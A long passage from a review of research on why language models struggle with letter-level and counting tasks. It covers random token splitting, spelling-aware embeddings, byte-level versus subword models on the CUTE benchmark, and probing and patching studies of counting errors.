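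They also tested how a model interprets a word split into one-letter tokens. Llama 3.1 got 92% right when asked to repeat such words and correct any typos. But it scored 56%, close to guessing, when asked which of two words was misspelled, such as a correct "farmer" in single letters and "farme" in ordinary tokens. The model recognises the word but can't tell whether it is spelled correctly. This makes it a poor subject for tests of spelling, so a score that stays flat after splitting, like Xu and Ma's, can't rule out tokenization as the cause.

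### Splitting tokens at random during training

Changes made in training avoid this problem, because the model gets used to the new splits. Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *STOCHASTOK*, did this with a small addition to the usual procedure:

1. Tokenize the training text as usual.
2. Pick a token at random and look for ways to cut it into two pieces that are both in the vocabulary. "Hug" might become "h" and "ug", or "hu" and "g".
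3. Choose one of those cuts at random and make it. If there is none, leave the token alone.
4. Repeat until the number of attempts equals a tenth of the number of tokens.

A piece can be split again, so a word sometimes ends up in three or more pieces. Splitting doesn't change the vocabulary, so a developer can turn it on or off at any time.

Random splitting gives a model more of the varied splits that Kaushal and Mahowald described as a clue to spelling in ordinary text. They had tried it only on simple word embeddings, with little effect. Sims and colleagues trained transformers of 50 million parameters with and without random splits, then fine-tuned each on multiple-choice word games, such as which of "reason", "step", "continent" and "their" has the most n's. The model with random splits soon answered almost perfectly. The ordinary one never reached high accuracy, and neither did a model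 with no earlier training. A model trained with BPE-dropout, an older technique that randomly skips some of the tokenizer's merges, scored between the random-split model and the ordinary one. Random splits did not lower scores on standard language benchmarks, and their advantage on the word games also appeared in models with 275 million parameters.

Sims and colleagues fine-tuned all the models with ordinary tokens, so the successful model couldn't see the letters in its questions any better than the others could. It succeeded because it had learned which letters its tokens contain, which counts against the strict version of the hypothesis. But tokenization was still the reason the ordinary model lacked this knowledge, since the two models had the same design and training text.

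A repeat of the comparison used GPT-2, which had already been trained on ordinary tokens. After 7,000 more training steps with random splits, it learned the word games much better. The same number of extra steps with ordinary tokens made no difference, so the improvement didn't come from the additional text.

These models are very small, and larger ones don't seem to need words split into letters. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the same games, using ordinary tokens throughout, and it reached 94.0%. Ordinary tokens evidently delay this kind of learning without preventing it, which agrees with the spelling results for PaLM.

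That Llama model had apparently solved the games by learning which answers go with particular tokens. When Steger and colleagues cut its test questions into tokens at random, its accuracy fell by 29.8 points, and when they searched for the most damaging split, it fell to 6.1%. A model that worked from letters should have handled the new splits, because the text was the same every time and smaller tokens leave fewer letters hidden.

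Fine-tuning with random splits removed most of the weakness:

| Splits during fine-tuning | Accuracy, usual tokens | Change with random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0 | −29.8 |
| StochasTok, one attempt per ten tokens | 94.8 | −11.7 |
| StochasTok, one attempt per two tokens | 94.8 | −0.5 |
| Uniform sampling, one split per ten tokens | 93.8 | −4.8 |

Steger and colleagues designed the method in the last row because StochasTok can't produce every possible split. For example, StochasTok never splits "revolution" into "re", "vol", "ution", because it works by cutting tokens in two and neither "revol" nor "volution" is in their example vocabulary. StochasTok also produces some splits more often than others. The difference between the methods matters most when splits are rare or an attacker chooses them. Against the most damaging splits, the model with uniform sampling kept 69.6%.

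Accuracy on ordinary tokens is nearly the same in all four rows. Random splits made this model more robust but hardly better at letter questions, so they reduced its dependence on familiar tokens.

### Supplying the letters along with the token

A developer can also keep the tokens as they are and give the model their letters through a side channel. The module that Cosma and colleagues added to their small transformers works like this:

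1. The main network receives tokens as usual. A second network, with a single layer and half the width, receives the letters of the same tokens.
2. Each letter comes with a marker for its position inside its token, so "tar" and "rat" look different.
3. In every layer of the main network, each token can draw on its own letters and those of earlier tokens. A mask blocks the letters of later tokens, which would give away the answer.
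4. The main network still writes whole tokens, so its output is no longer than before.

With the module, the models learned the letter tasks much earlier. It also brought large improvements on Wikipedia text with the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 2. The models receive the letters both in training and in every question, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the letters in a question from the effect of having learned them in training. It does show that the models learned slowly because they lacked information about letters, provided that the gain doesn't come from the module's extra machinery.

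*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* includes a control for that possibility. Its method changes only the embedding, which for a token t becomes

½ × (T(t) + C(t)),

where T(t) is the usual learned row for the token and C(t) is built from its spelling. To get C(t), the program takes the first 16 bytes of the token, looks up a learned row for each byte, rotates the numbers in each row by an amount that depends on the byte's position, and adds the rows together. It then scales the sum to about the same size as T(t). This needs only 256 extra rows, one for each possible byte.

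The researchers trained pairs of models on the same data in the same order. On words of 4 to 10 letters, the largest pair, with about 800 million parameters, scored as follows:

| Task | Ordinary embeddings | With spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Reverse the word | 0% | 0% |

Counting accuracy more than doubled but was still very poor. If the researchers chose their letters as Xu and Ma did, a program that always answered "1" would have done far better than either model.

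The model with spelling also predicted ordinary text slightly better, an improvement worth about 8% more computing power. To find out where it came from, the researchers removed or scrambled parts of the method and measured the test loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better:

| Embedding | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.912 |
| With spelling | 2.897 |
| With spelling, letter order removed | 2.899 |
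| With the first letter only | 2.907 |
| With the spelling of some other token, chosen at random | 2.901 |

On test loss, a wrong spelling gave almost three quarters of the benefit of the right one. Most of the general improvement therefore doesn't come from knowing how words are spelled, so it isn't evidence that hidden letters hold models back in ordinary text. The researchers call the result surprising and don't explain it. They didn't run this control on the letter tasks, where it's hard to see how a wrong spelling could help.

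Neither model could reverse words. They typically repeated the word unchanged, writing "wheat" instead of "taehw", even though one model's input contained the letters in order. Cosma and colleagues' tasks also included reversing words, but their models were trained on those tasks throughout, whereas these two were trained only on ordinary text and given three examples in the prompt.

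## Do models that read bytes do better on the same tasks?

The two models that repeated "wheat" instead of reversing it both used subword tokens, although one of them had spelling mixed into its embeddings. In a more direct test, researchers train two models of the same design on the same text, one with subword tokens and the other with raw bytes, and ask both the same questions. An English letter is one byte, so the byte-level model receives every letter of every word and never has to learn which letters a token contains. If hidden letters cause the failures, the byte-level model should succeed where the subword model fails, and the two should be about equally good at tasks on whole words.

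A byte-level model and a subword model can't be matched in every respect. English text has about four and a half bytes per subword token, so a byte-level model processes about four and a half times as many positions for the same text. If the two models are the same size and read the same text, the byte-level one does far more computation. To keep the computation equal, researchers have to make the byte-level model smaller, give it less text, or shorten the sequence inside it.

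### How byte-level models keep the cost down

A "flat" byte-level model runs every layer on every byte. Many recent designs group the bytes instead:

1. A few layers process the bytes one at a time.
2. The model marks where each group ends and keeps one list of numbers per group, often the one at the group's last byte.
3. The large middle part of the network works only on the groups, so its sequence is about as short as with subword tokens.
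4. The model spreads the result back over the individual bytes, adds the details saved from step 1, and uses a few final layers to write the next byte.

Groups can end at spaces, at points where the next byte is hard to predict, or where a subword tokenizer would split the text. In all these designs, only the first and last layers work on single letters. The middle layers receive one summary per group, much as an ordinary model receives one embedding per token.

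### Flat models that had practised

In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a byte version and a subword version of a flat model at each of five sizes, from 200 million to 3 billion parameters. The subword models had a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. At each size, both versions trained on the same collection of web text for the same number of steps.

Before the test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on a mix of chat data, exam questions, school maths problems and "CUTE-style tasks", meaning the same kinds of letter and word edits that the CUTE benchmark contains. So every model had practised for the test. Wang and colleagues don't give the share of these exercises in the mix. They then ran CUTE with four worked examples per question and told the models to reply with only the final answer. These are some of the scores in percent:

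| Task | Subword, 200M: English words | Subword, 3B: English words | Subword, 3B: random strings | Subword, 3B: words in a sentence | Byte, 200M: English words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell out | 51.7 | 81.8 | 99.8 | | 99.8 |
| Contains | 67.2 | 78.6 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 |
| Insert | 17.3 | 31.5 | 95.1 | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| Delete | 24.1 | 41.1 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Substitute | 17.2 | 32.0 | 94.8 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
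| Swap | 4.0 | 18.0 | 89.5 | 98.8 | 99.5 |

(Wang and colleagues rescaled the "contains" scores so that guessing earns 0 instead of 50.)

The smallest byte-level model beat a subword model with fifteen times as many parameters on every letter task with English words. The subword model could follow the instructions, since it did so almost perfectly when the tasks used whole words instead of letters.

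These scores also suggest that token-based models do better on random strings because the tokens are shorter, rather than because there are no familiar words to mislead them. The byte-level models had learned the same words from the same text, yet they scored at least 99% on letter edits in both English words and random strings. If familiarity alone caused the errors, it should have hurt the byte-level models too. Wang and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

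The byte and subword models differed in other ways. Only the byte-level models received two additions to their training:

- **Token superposition.** For the first 30% of training steps, the model reads averages of four neighbouring bytes and predicts the next four together, which gets it through more text in the same number of steps.
- **Hash embeddings.** The input for each byte also includes learned numbers for the five to eight bytes that end there.

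Neither is likely to explain a jump from 31.5% to over 99%. Averaging four bytes even blurs the order of the letters. The extra computation isn't a good explanation either. By Wang and colleagues' formulas, training the smallest byte-level model took roughly a sixth as much computation as training the largest subword model, and the byte-level model still did much better.

Byte-level models also do better when the letters come from a picture. Wang and colleagues connected both kinds of model to the same frozen image encoder and asked them to transcribe text, including meaningless strings such as "ntishgcwi". On the OCRBench benchmark, the 3-billion-parameter byte-level model scored 42.4% and the matching subword model scored 34.7%. Both received the image in the same form, so part of the advantage probably comes from how they produce text. A subword model has to find a series of tokens that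 together spell the string, while a byte-level model can write one letter after another.

#### Ordinary ability and the problem with comparing losses

Byte-level and subword models are much closer on ordinary tasks. Across 21 question-answering tests, the largest byte-level model averaged 58.6% and its subword twin 56.8%. Wang and colleagues also compared how well the models predicted unseen text, measured in bits per byte, where lower is better. The byte-level models did better than subword models with the same number of parameters, but worse than subword models that used the same amount of computation. When they ran the subword models' layers four times, most of the byte-level models' lead in prediction disappeared, so that lead seems to come mainly from extra computation.

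Researchers use bits per byte because they consider it fair to any tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, show that it isn't. The measure is a product:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (bits per token)

An untrained model that gives every entry in a vocabulary of size V the same probability has a loss of log₂ V bits per token. With Wang and colleagues' byte vocabulary of 256, that is 8 bits per byte. With their subword vocabulary, it is 15.6 bits per token, and at 4.56 bytes per token that comes to about 3.4 bits per byte, less than half the byte model's loss.

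Schaeffer and Koyejo also examined models that other researchers had trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers. Bits per byte barely predicted the models' scores on tests of grammar, maths and code. The strongest of the four correlations was −0.30, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. A small difference in loss between a byte-level model and a subword model is therefore weak evidence about what either can do. CUTE avoids this problem because it counts answers that are exactly correct.

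### A byte-level model with no letter exercises

Videau, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2025), in *From Bytes to Ideas*, got a very different result from a closely matched pair. Their byte-level model, AU-Net, groups bytes at spaces. It had 7.9 billion parameters, and its subword twin had 7.5 billion. Both trained on the same amount of mostly English web text, with nearly the same computation. Videau and colleagues mention no letter exercises, so these models came to CUTE with only what ordinary text had taught them:

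| Task | Letters: subword | Letters: AU-Net | Words: subword | Words: AU-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell out | 91.5 | 97.3 | | |
| Join up spaced letters | 80.6 | 91.7 | | |
| Contains | 66.7 | 59.8 | 69.9 | 61.3 |
| Delete | 16.4 | 22.3 | 29.6 | 20.6 |
| Insert | 9.6 | 7.8 | 15.9 | 6.5 |
| Substitute | 7.6 | 12.3 | 37.5 | 21.2 |
| Swap | 1.6 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 3.3 |

(Here guessing earns 50 on "contains".)

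AU-Net was better at spelling than its subword counterpart, and Videau and colleagues conclude that byte-level models do better on letter tasks and subword models on word tasks. But the byte-level advantage is small outside spelling. AU-Net spelled 97.3% of words correctly, so it could find the letters, yet it got only 7.8% of the insertions right. On "contains", where the model must say whether a letter is in a word, AU-Net did worse than its counterpart even though its input included every letter of the word.

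The word columns suggest why. The subword model receives whole words as units, but only 15.9% of its word insertions and 5.5% of its word swaps were correct. These models could barely carry out the edits on anything. Ordinary web text contains plenty of spelling but very few instructions to put a b after every e, and four worked examples weren't enough to teach the operation. A model that can't insert a word in a sentence will probably fail to insert a letter in a word, even if its input shows the letters.

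AU-Net also had only a few layers that processed single bytes, so comparing the pair can't separate the effect of too little practice from the effect of the middle layers lacking access to single bytes.

### Separating practice from bytes

In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of practice separately. They converted Olmo 3, an open subword model with 7 billion parameters, into a byte-level model in two stages. They first froze the main network and trained small byte-level parts at its two ends to imitate the old tokenizer and embeddings. One of these parts learned to place boundaries between groups of bytes where the tokenizer would have cut, with over 99% accuracy. They then trained the whole model on about 39 billion tokens of text.

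Minixhofer and colleagues added letter exercises to this text, such as spelling and reversing words and swapping, deleting or replacing letters. The exercises came to about 75 million tokens, or 0.04% of the mix, and used 150,000 English words, none of them from the CUTE test. They were included because byte-level models had not learned this skill without them in such a short training run.

They then gave Olmo 3 the same further training on the same mix while leaving its tokenizer in place. The table shows the average CUTE scores, and scores on EXECUTE, its multilingual extension:

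| Model | Input | Added exercises | CUTE | EXECUTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvaByte | bytes, flat | | 50.8 | 43.8 |
| BLT | bytes, grouped | | 52.3 | 46.3 |
| TFree-Hat | bytes, grouped | | 54.2 | 41.6 |
| Olmo 3 | subword | | 56.9 | 55.1 |
| Olmo 3, trained further | subword | 0.04% | 72.9 | 69.2 |
| Bolmo | bytes, grouped | 0.04% | 78.6 | 71.6 |

Further training on the mix raised the subword model's CUTE score by 16 points, and replacing the tokenizer with bytes added another 5.7, so most of Bolmo's lead over the original Olmo 3 comes from the extra training.

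The subword model improved even though the exercises left out all of CUTE's test words. Most of those words are single tokens, so practice couldn't have taught the model how to spell them. It must have learned much of their spelling in earlier training, and the exercises mainly taught it to use that information. English exercises also helped on EXECUTE, which is mostly in other languages, and this supports the same conclusion.

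Three byte-level models that other researchers had trained from scratch all scored below the original Olmo 3 on CUTE. The comparisons aren't matched, since Olmo 3 probably trained on much more text. EvaByte, one of the three, got only about half the answers right even though it is flat, meaning every layer has access to the individual letters.

### Which layers need the letters?

*Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (Edman and Fraser, 2026), by two of the researchers behind CUTE, investigates why grouped models such as Bolmo fall short. Edman and Fraser trained small models from scratch, with about 100 million and 400 million parameters, and varied which layers worked on bytes and which on whole words. After ordinary training, they gave every model 500 examples of each CUTE exercise in one of two ways. The "pure" version contained only exercises, while the "diluted" version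 was 1% exercises and 99% ordinary web text.

These are the CUTE scores for some of the larger models, which had 24 layers:

| Design | Pure | Diluted | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 layers on bytes | 97.5 | 55.8 | 1.0 |
| 6 byte layers spread among 18 word layers | 91.8 | 44.3 | 2.0 |
| 1 byte layer, then 18 word layers, then 5 byte layers | 92.0 | 17.8 | 2.0 |
| Subword model | 46.4 | 33.1 | 3.2 |

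The third design most resembles Bolmo and BLT. In the diluted version it scored about half as high as the subword model, even though it receives every letter and the subword model doesn't. The model that worked on bytes throughout scored highest in both versions, but it took more than three times as long to train as the subword model.

Even with full access, the all-byte model lost more than 40 points when the same number of examples was diluted with ordinary text. Edman and Fraser give this as a reason for Bolmo's modest score, since exercises made up only 0.04% of its training data.

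In the smaller models, Edman and Fraser also separated the two halves of a transformer layer: attention and the feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. They kept one byte layer at each end and changed the ten layers between them:

| The ten middle layers | Pure CUTE score |
|---|---|
| Attention and feed-forward on words | 0.0 |
| Attention on words, feed-forward on bytes | 1.4 |
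| Attention on bytes, feed-forward on words | 64.0 |
| Attention and feed-forward on bytes | 94.0 |

So the layers need to be able to attend to single letters. This makes sense for editing tasks, which are mostly copying. To turn "there" into "thebreb", a model has to find the next letter to copy at each step, and attention is the part of the model that fetches information from a particular position.

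The best place for the byte layers is less clear. In the smaller models with pure exercises, a design with most of its byte layers late in the network scored 78.5, and one with most of them early scored 16.6. In the larger models with diluted exercises, the early design did better, scoring 51.2 against 30.5. Wang and colleagues found that a flat model doesn't need single bytes in every layer. Without retraining their 1-billion-parameter model, they made seven of its last eight layers work on averages of about four bytes of the question, and its CUTE score hardly changed. The model still processed its own answer one byte at a time.

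### Why the studies disagree

The results look contradictory only if reading bytes is supposed to be enough. Letter insertion, the task with the most extreme scores, shows how access and practice combine:

| | Ordinary text only | Letter exercises as well |
|---|---|---|
| Subword tokens | 9.6 (AU-Net's twin) | 17.3 to 31.5 (Wang and colleagues) |
| Bytes | 7.8 (AU-Net) | 99.2 to 99.8 (Wang and colleagues) |

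The comparison across columns is rough, because the columns come from different studies and AU-Net groups its bytes while Wang and colleagues' models do not. But the pattern is too strong for model size to explain. AU-Net has more than twice as many parameters as the largest model in the right-hand column.

Practice should help a byte-level model more than one that reads tokens, because the byte-level model has direct access to letters. For that model, "insert a b after every e" is a rule for copying letters, and all English words use the same 26, so it can apply a rule learned on some words to the rest. Edman and Fraser's results fit this, since a byte-level model with only 100 million parameters reached 94% after 500 examples per task.

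A subword model has to learn the same rule and also the letters in each token it applies the rule to. It then has to choose tokens that spell the altered word. Exercises can teach the rule, but they cover the spelling of only the tokens they contain. The model has to learn the other spellings from ordinary text, which is slow. Larger subword models have learned more of them, which may be why insertion improved from 17.3% to 31.5% as Wang and colleagues' models grew. Random strings are made from a small set of short tokens, so the model sees the same ones repeatedly in the exercises, which may be why it edits those strings so well.

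This also explains the remark by Hou and colleagues that byte-level models still struggle with letter tasks. The remark is true of EvaByte, BLT and AU-Net, which had no known practice at such tasks, but it isn't evidence against the weaker version of the hypothesis, that hidden letters make these tasks harder. Only comparisons in which both models practised can test that version. In these, flat byte-level models always beat the subword model. Among Edman and Fraser's larger models, the flat model led by 23 points in the diluted test and 51 in the pure one. Results were mixed when most layers worked on groups. The larger model most like Bolmo beat the subword model by 46 points in the pure test but trailed it by 15 in the diluted one. A smaller model with ten of its twelve layers working on words scored almost nothing in either test, well below the subword model of its size.

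## Is counting itself the weak step?

CUTE, the benchmark on which the byte-level models did so well, asks models to spell, insert, delete and swap letters but not to count them. A model that reads every letter could still miscount them. GPT-4o mini may be an example. When it answered immediately, it usually miscounted the letters in long strings of a's and b's, even though each letter was its own token.

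This suggests a rival to the tokenizer blindness hypothesis. Perhaps language models are bad at counting anything, and letters are just the example people noticed. If so, models should also miscount whole words, which tokenization doesn't hide, and the transformer's design might explain why.

### How a transformer could count

A transformer gathers information from earlier positions through attention, which takes a weighted average, and an average does not preserve the total. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) points out that if you write a sequence twice in a row, every count doubles but every average stays the same. A transformer with no information about positions would give the same answer for both sequences. It could work out what share of the items are a's, but not how many there are.

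Real models do have information about positions, which lets them get around this. One method that Yehudai and colleagues describe is a histogram. It works if the embedding has enough room to give each different item a slot of its own. For the sequence a a b c, the embeddings could be

a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0), c = (0, 0, 1).

Averaging the one-hot vectors over the four positions gives (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and multiplying by the length gives (2, 1, 1), the counts of all the items. The model then only has to look up the entry for the item in question.

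The histogram breaks down when the number of different items, m, is larger than the number of values in the embedding, d. The items then have to share slots, so each copy of one item adds a little to the count of another. If m is at least twice d, some pair of items must overlap by at least

1 / √(2d − 1).

With d = 1,000 the overlap is about 0.022, so 500 copies of one item would add 11 to the count of the other.

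A model can also count without slots by attending only to copies of the item and dividing its attention equally among them, so that seven copies each get a weight of 1/7. It must then turn 1/7 back into 7. Yehudai and colleagues prove that, to do this, a feed-forward network with one hidden layer needs a number of units proportional to the length of the longest sequence it must handle. A model of fixed size could therefore count this way only in texts up to some maximum length.

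They then trained small transformers from scratch, with embeddings of 8 to 128 values, on sequences in which each item appeared ten times on average. The number of different items at which accuracy fell below 80% rose roughly in proportion to the embedding size, as the histogram account predicts. They also gave Google's Gemini 1.5 lists of numbers. Its errors grew as the lists contained more distinct numbers, and were larger than on lists of the same length with only two distinct numbers.

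The theory explains "strawberry" poorly, though. It assumes that the model receives every item as a separate token, so it doesn't cover letters hidden inside tokens. Even if the letters were visible, English has only 26 of them, and large models have embeddings of thousands of values. If letters overlapped by the 0.022 above, the other nine letters of a ten-letter word could add at most 0.2 to a count, which rounding would remove.

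Models also fail at counting tasks that should pose no obstacle under the theory. In a revised version of the paper, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 miscounted the 1s in a list containing only 0s and 1s.

### Words with more different letters

Xu and Ma tested directly whether the number of different letters in a word predicts errors, using four sets of 500 words. In two sets, every word had the same length (8 or 12 letters) and the number of different letters varied. In the other two, every word had the same number of different letters (4 or 8) and the length varied.

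GPT-4o's accuracy didn't fall as the number of different letters rose. It did fall as words grew longer than about ten letters, and Llama 3 showed a similar trend. Xu and Ma conclude that an excess of different letters isn't the cause. This is sound for words, but it doesn't test the theorem, because twelve different letters is far below the size of GPT-4o's embedding.

The flat result is harder to reconcile with Fu and colleagues' finding that repeated letters cause errors. Among words of the same length, those with more different letters have fewer repeats, so accuracy should have risen with the number of different letters. The scoring may explain the conflict. Xu and Ma asked about one randomly chosen letter per word, often one that occurs only once, while Fu and colleagues marked a word wrong if the count of any letter was off.

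### Counting apples

The cleanest way to separate counting from hidden letters is to ask about whole words. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. In all five models the list is exactly ten tokens, so the tokenizer hides nothing that matters. These are the models' answers:

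| Model | Ten apples | Ten apples, with commas | Nine apples and a banana | Ten different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct answer* | *10* | *10* | *9* | *10* |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 14 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 8 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Three of the five models miscounted ten visible words, and none gave the right answer when a banana replaced one apple. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model still answered 10, the length of the list. It may have estimated the length without counting the apples, which would also explain its correct answer in the first column.

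The errors depended on details unrelated to visibility. With commas, two models answered the first question correctly. The smallest Llama model answered 8 for ten copies of "apple", "cat", "the" or "X", but counted ten 1s and ten 0s correctly. When Venkatesh reworded the question in five ways, the larger Llama model gave 14 once, 8 twice and the correct 10 twice. Each cell in the table comes from one prompt, so a different wording could have changed many entries.

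### Counting the items in a list

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, used more prompts and larger models. They gave seven models bracketed lists of 3 to 15 items, asked how many items each list contained, and told the models to reply with only a number. Some lists contained common English words, while others contained random strings of consonants and digits, which took about four times as many tokens.

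| Model | Common words, % correct | Random strings, % correct | Typical wrong answer on common words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 86 | 93 | too high |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 70 | 92 | a nearby even number |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 58 | 77 | a nearby even number |
| Qwen 32B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 | 45 | 70 | a nearby even number |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 43 | 54 | too low |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 38 | 46 | a nearby even number |
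| OLMo 2, 32B | 30 | 45 | 8, 9 or 11 |

Every model did better on the random strings, which should have been the hardest to count if splitting items into many tokens made counting harder. Ait Hou and colleagues caution that random strings are more distinctive than common nouns, which may make them easier to keep apart, so the result doesn't rule out every effect of the input.

They also found that models fail in different ways on identical prompts. Qwen 32B correctly counted every list of ten common words but only 5% of the lists of eleven, for which it tended to answer 12. Its accuracy recovered on lists of twelve. Llama's wrong answers were nearly always too low. These patterns are evidence against a cause that all transformers share, such as averaging in attention, which should produce more similar errors that grow steadily with length.

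Training seems to shape these habits. The Qwen models already did better on even lengths than on odd ones before instruction training, which widened the gap from 47 points to 77 in the 32-billion-parameter model. Ait Hou and colleagues found no excess in OLMo's training data of the wrong answers OLMo gives most often, so the origin of the habits remains unknown.

Models do miscount things they can see, but most of these errors involve larger numbers than a typical letter question does. The smallest Qwen model in Venkatesh's test counted up to eight apples correctly, and "strawberry" has only three r's. Poor counting can explain errors on long strings better than errors on short words.

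### Is the right count somewhere inside the model?

A model might also work out the right number but give a different answer. Datta and colleagues argue that this happens in letter counting. They base this on the 10,000 letter-counting questions on which small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, did about as well as guessing. For the base models, each question was an unfinished sentence, such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". Datta and colleagues took the most likely next token as the answer, so the model had to count in a single step.

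Llama spread its answers nearly evenly over 1, 2 and 3, whatever the word, while the base Qwen and Gemma models tended to answer "1". The versions trained to follow instructions reached only about 40% accuracy, mostly by alternating between 1 and 2.

Both studies tested Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters. Its instruction-trained version answered 10 for ten apples but "1" to most letter questions, so its errors on letters can't just come from trouble producing numbers above one. That favours an explanation specific to letters, although the apple question may have tested the model's ability to judge length instead of its ability to count.

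#### Probes

Datta and colleagues trained a probe for each letter at each layer to predict how often the letter occurs in a word. They tested it on words that weren't in its training set. For Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy depended on the position from which the probe read the model's internal numbers:

| Position | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| A single token of the word | above 90% in the early layers |
| The last token of the word | above 80% |
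| The last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer | below 80% |

They infer that the model has the letter counts of its tokens, combines them into a count for the word, and loses part of that information before it answers. The probes could also recover the right count for questions the model got wrong.

This inference has the same weakness that Sato and Sasano found in earlier letter probes, which could beat chance by detecting only length. Datta and colleagues argue that they need no further control because the test words were new to the probe. That prevents memorisation, but it doesn't remove the link between length and count. The letter-count probes of Acharya and colleagues did no better than predictors that used facts such as length. Guessing is also easier for some letters than others. Few words contain two q's, so the probe for q mostly has to choose between zero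 and one.

#### The logit lens

At the last layer, a model converts its internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and then into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. For about 100 questions that the model answered wrongly, Datta and colleagues tracked the gap

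Δₚ = P(the model's answer) − P(the correct answer)

from layer to layer. It widened towards the end of the network. In Qwen2.5 3B, they attribute about 4 points to the feed-forward part of the second-to-last layer, 9 to the attention in the last layer and 8 to its feed-forward part. In Llama 3.2 3B nearly all the effect, about 7.5 points, came from the last feed-forward part. They call these components "negative circuits" that suppress the correct answer.

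The choice of questions weakens this evidence. The model answered all of them wrongly, so the gap has to be positive by the last layer. In the early layers neither number has much probability, so the gap starts near zero and must rise somewhere. It would rise if the late layers overrode a correct answer, but also if they settled on "1" when no answer had been ahead. Telling these apart requires evidence that the correct number led at some earlier layer, and an average gap doesn't establish that for individual questions.

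#### Activation patching

Patching tests causes more directly, because it changes the model's internal numbers and records what happens to the answer. Datta and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Run a "clean" prompt, such as the number of a's in "apple", and save the internal numbers. The correct answer is 1.
2. Run a "corrupted" prompt that differs in the word, the letter or both, such as the number of a's in "ada".
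3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the output of one component with the saved output from the clean run.
4. Measure how far the model moves back towards the clean answer.

For the last step they use Δ, the score of the clean prompt's correct answer minus the average score of the two most likely wrong ones. The share of performance restored is

P = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted).

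Suppose Δ is 2 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, and patching one component raises Δ from −1 to 0.5. Then P = 1.5 / 3 = 0.5, so patching that component restores half the difference. A value of 0 means patching the component has no effect, and a negative value means it moves the model further from the correct answer.

No attention layer restored much. In Qwen2.5 3B, effects of under 5% were scattered over many layers, and Datta and colleagues found no attention head that specialises in carrying letter information to the answer. One head had a negative effect of 10 to 15%, which they present as support for suppression in the final layer, but they label that layer as 32 and the model has 36.

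They also kept only pairs in which the model already favoured the right answer on the clean prompt. For a model that nearly always answers "1", those must mostly be questions whose answer is 1. Patching then shows which components make the model favour "1", which may have little to do with counting.

### Letter counts in another Qwen model

As a supplement to their benchmark, Hou and colleagues probed the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Their probe reads the last token of a string and predicts how many times each letter appears in the string. The strings were ordinary words, words with typos, random letters and special symbols. As a baseline, they trained the same probe on shuffled labels, and it had an F1 score of about 0.16.

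The real probes did much better. Their scores were low at the embedding, where the last token has no information about the tokens before it, and rose sharply within two or three layers. They levelled off or fell slightly until about layer 20, then rose again for everything except ordinary words. This suggests that the model gathers letter information from the whole string in its early layers, without being asked to spell.

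Probe scores were highest for ordinary words and special symbols, followed by typos and then random letters. Hou and colleagues think this partly explains why models struggle with text that isn't made of familiar words. But on CUTE and in Larni and colleagues' tests, models were often better at letter tasks on random strings than on English words. A probe on the last token measures how much information has reached that position, but a model doing an edit can also attend to earlier tokens, so the probe's score doesn't necessarily predict what the model can do.

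Shuffled labels don't control for word length either. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe gives only some intuition about how a model processes letters and doesn't reveal the full mechanism.

### What happens when researchers remove the late components?

A probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. If a late component overwrites a correct count, switching that component off should restore the right answer. Datta and colleagues focused on locating the failure and didn't test repairs, but the studies of whole-word counting include tests of this kind.

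Venkatesh's probes recovered the number of apples almost perfectly from nearly every layer of the smallest Llama model. In layer 14 of 16, a feed-forward block changed the leading answer from 12 to 8. Switching the block off did not produce the correct answer for any list of 8 to 15 apples. With 9, 10 or 11 apples the answer stayed at 8, and with 12 or 15 it became 16.

The leading answer on entering the block was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 apples, so the block replaced one fixed number with another. This is evidence against the idea that the block overwrites a correct count. Only the probe recovered the true count, and it may have done so from the length of the prompt, because the lists contained only apples and each extra apple made the prompt one token longer.

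The larger Llama model gave better support for the overwriting account. It had originally answered 14 for 10, 11 and 12 apples. When Venkatesh replaced the output of one late block with that block's average output on lists of different words, the model gave the right answer for 8, 9 and 11 apples and was off by one for 10, 12 and 15.

Ait Hou and colleagues found the same mixture in larger models. Their probes recovered the true length of the list in 85% to 96% of cases where the model answered wrongly, compared with about 7% with shuffled labels. But a probe trained on lists of up to ten items predicted about ten for every longer list, so it hadn't learned a general signal for quantity.

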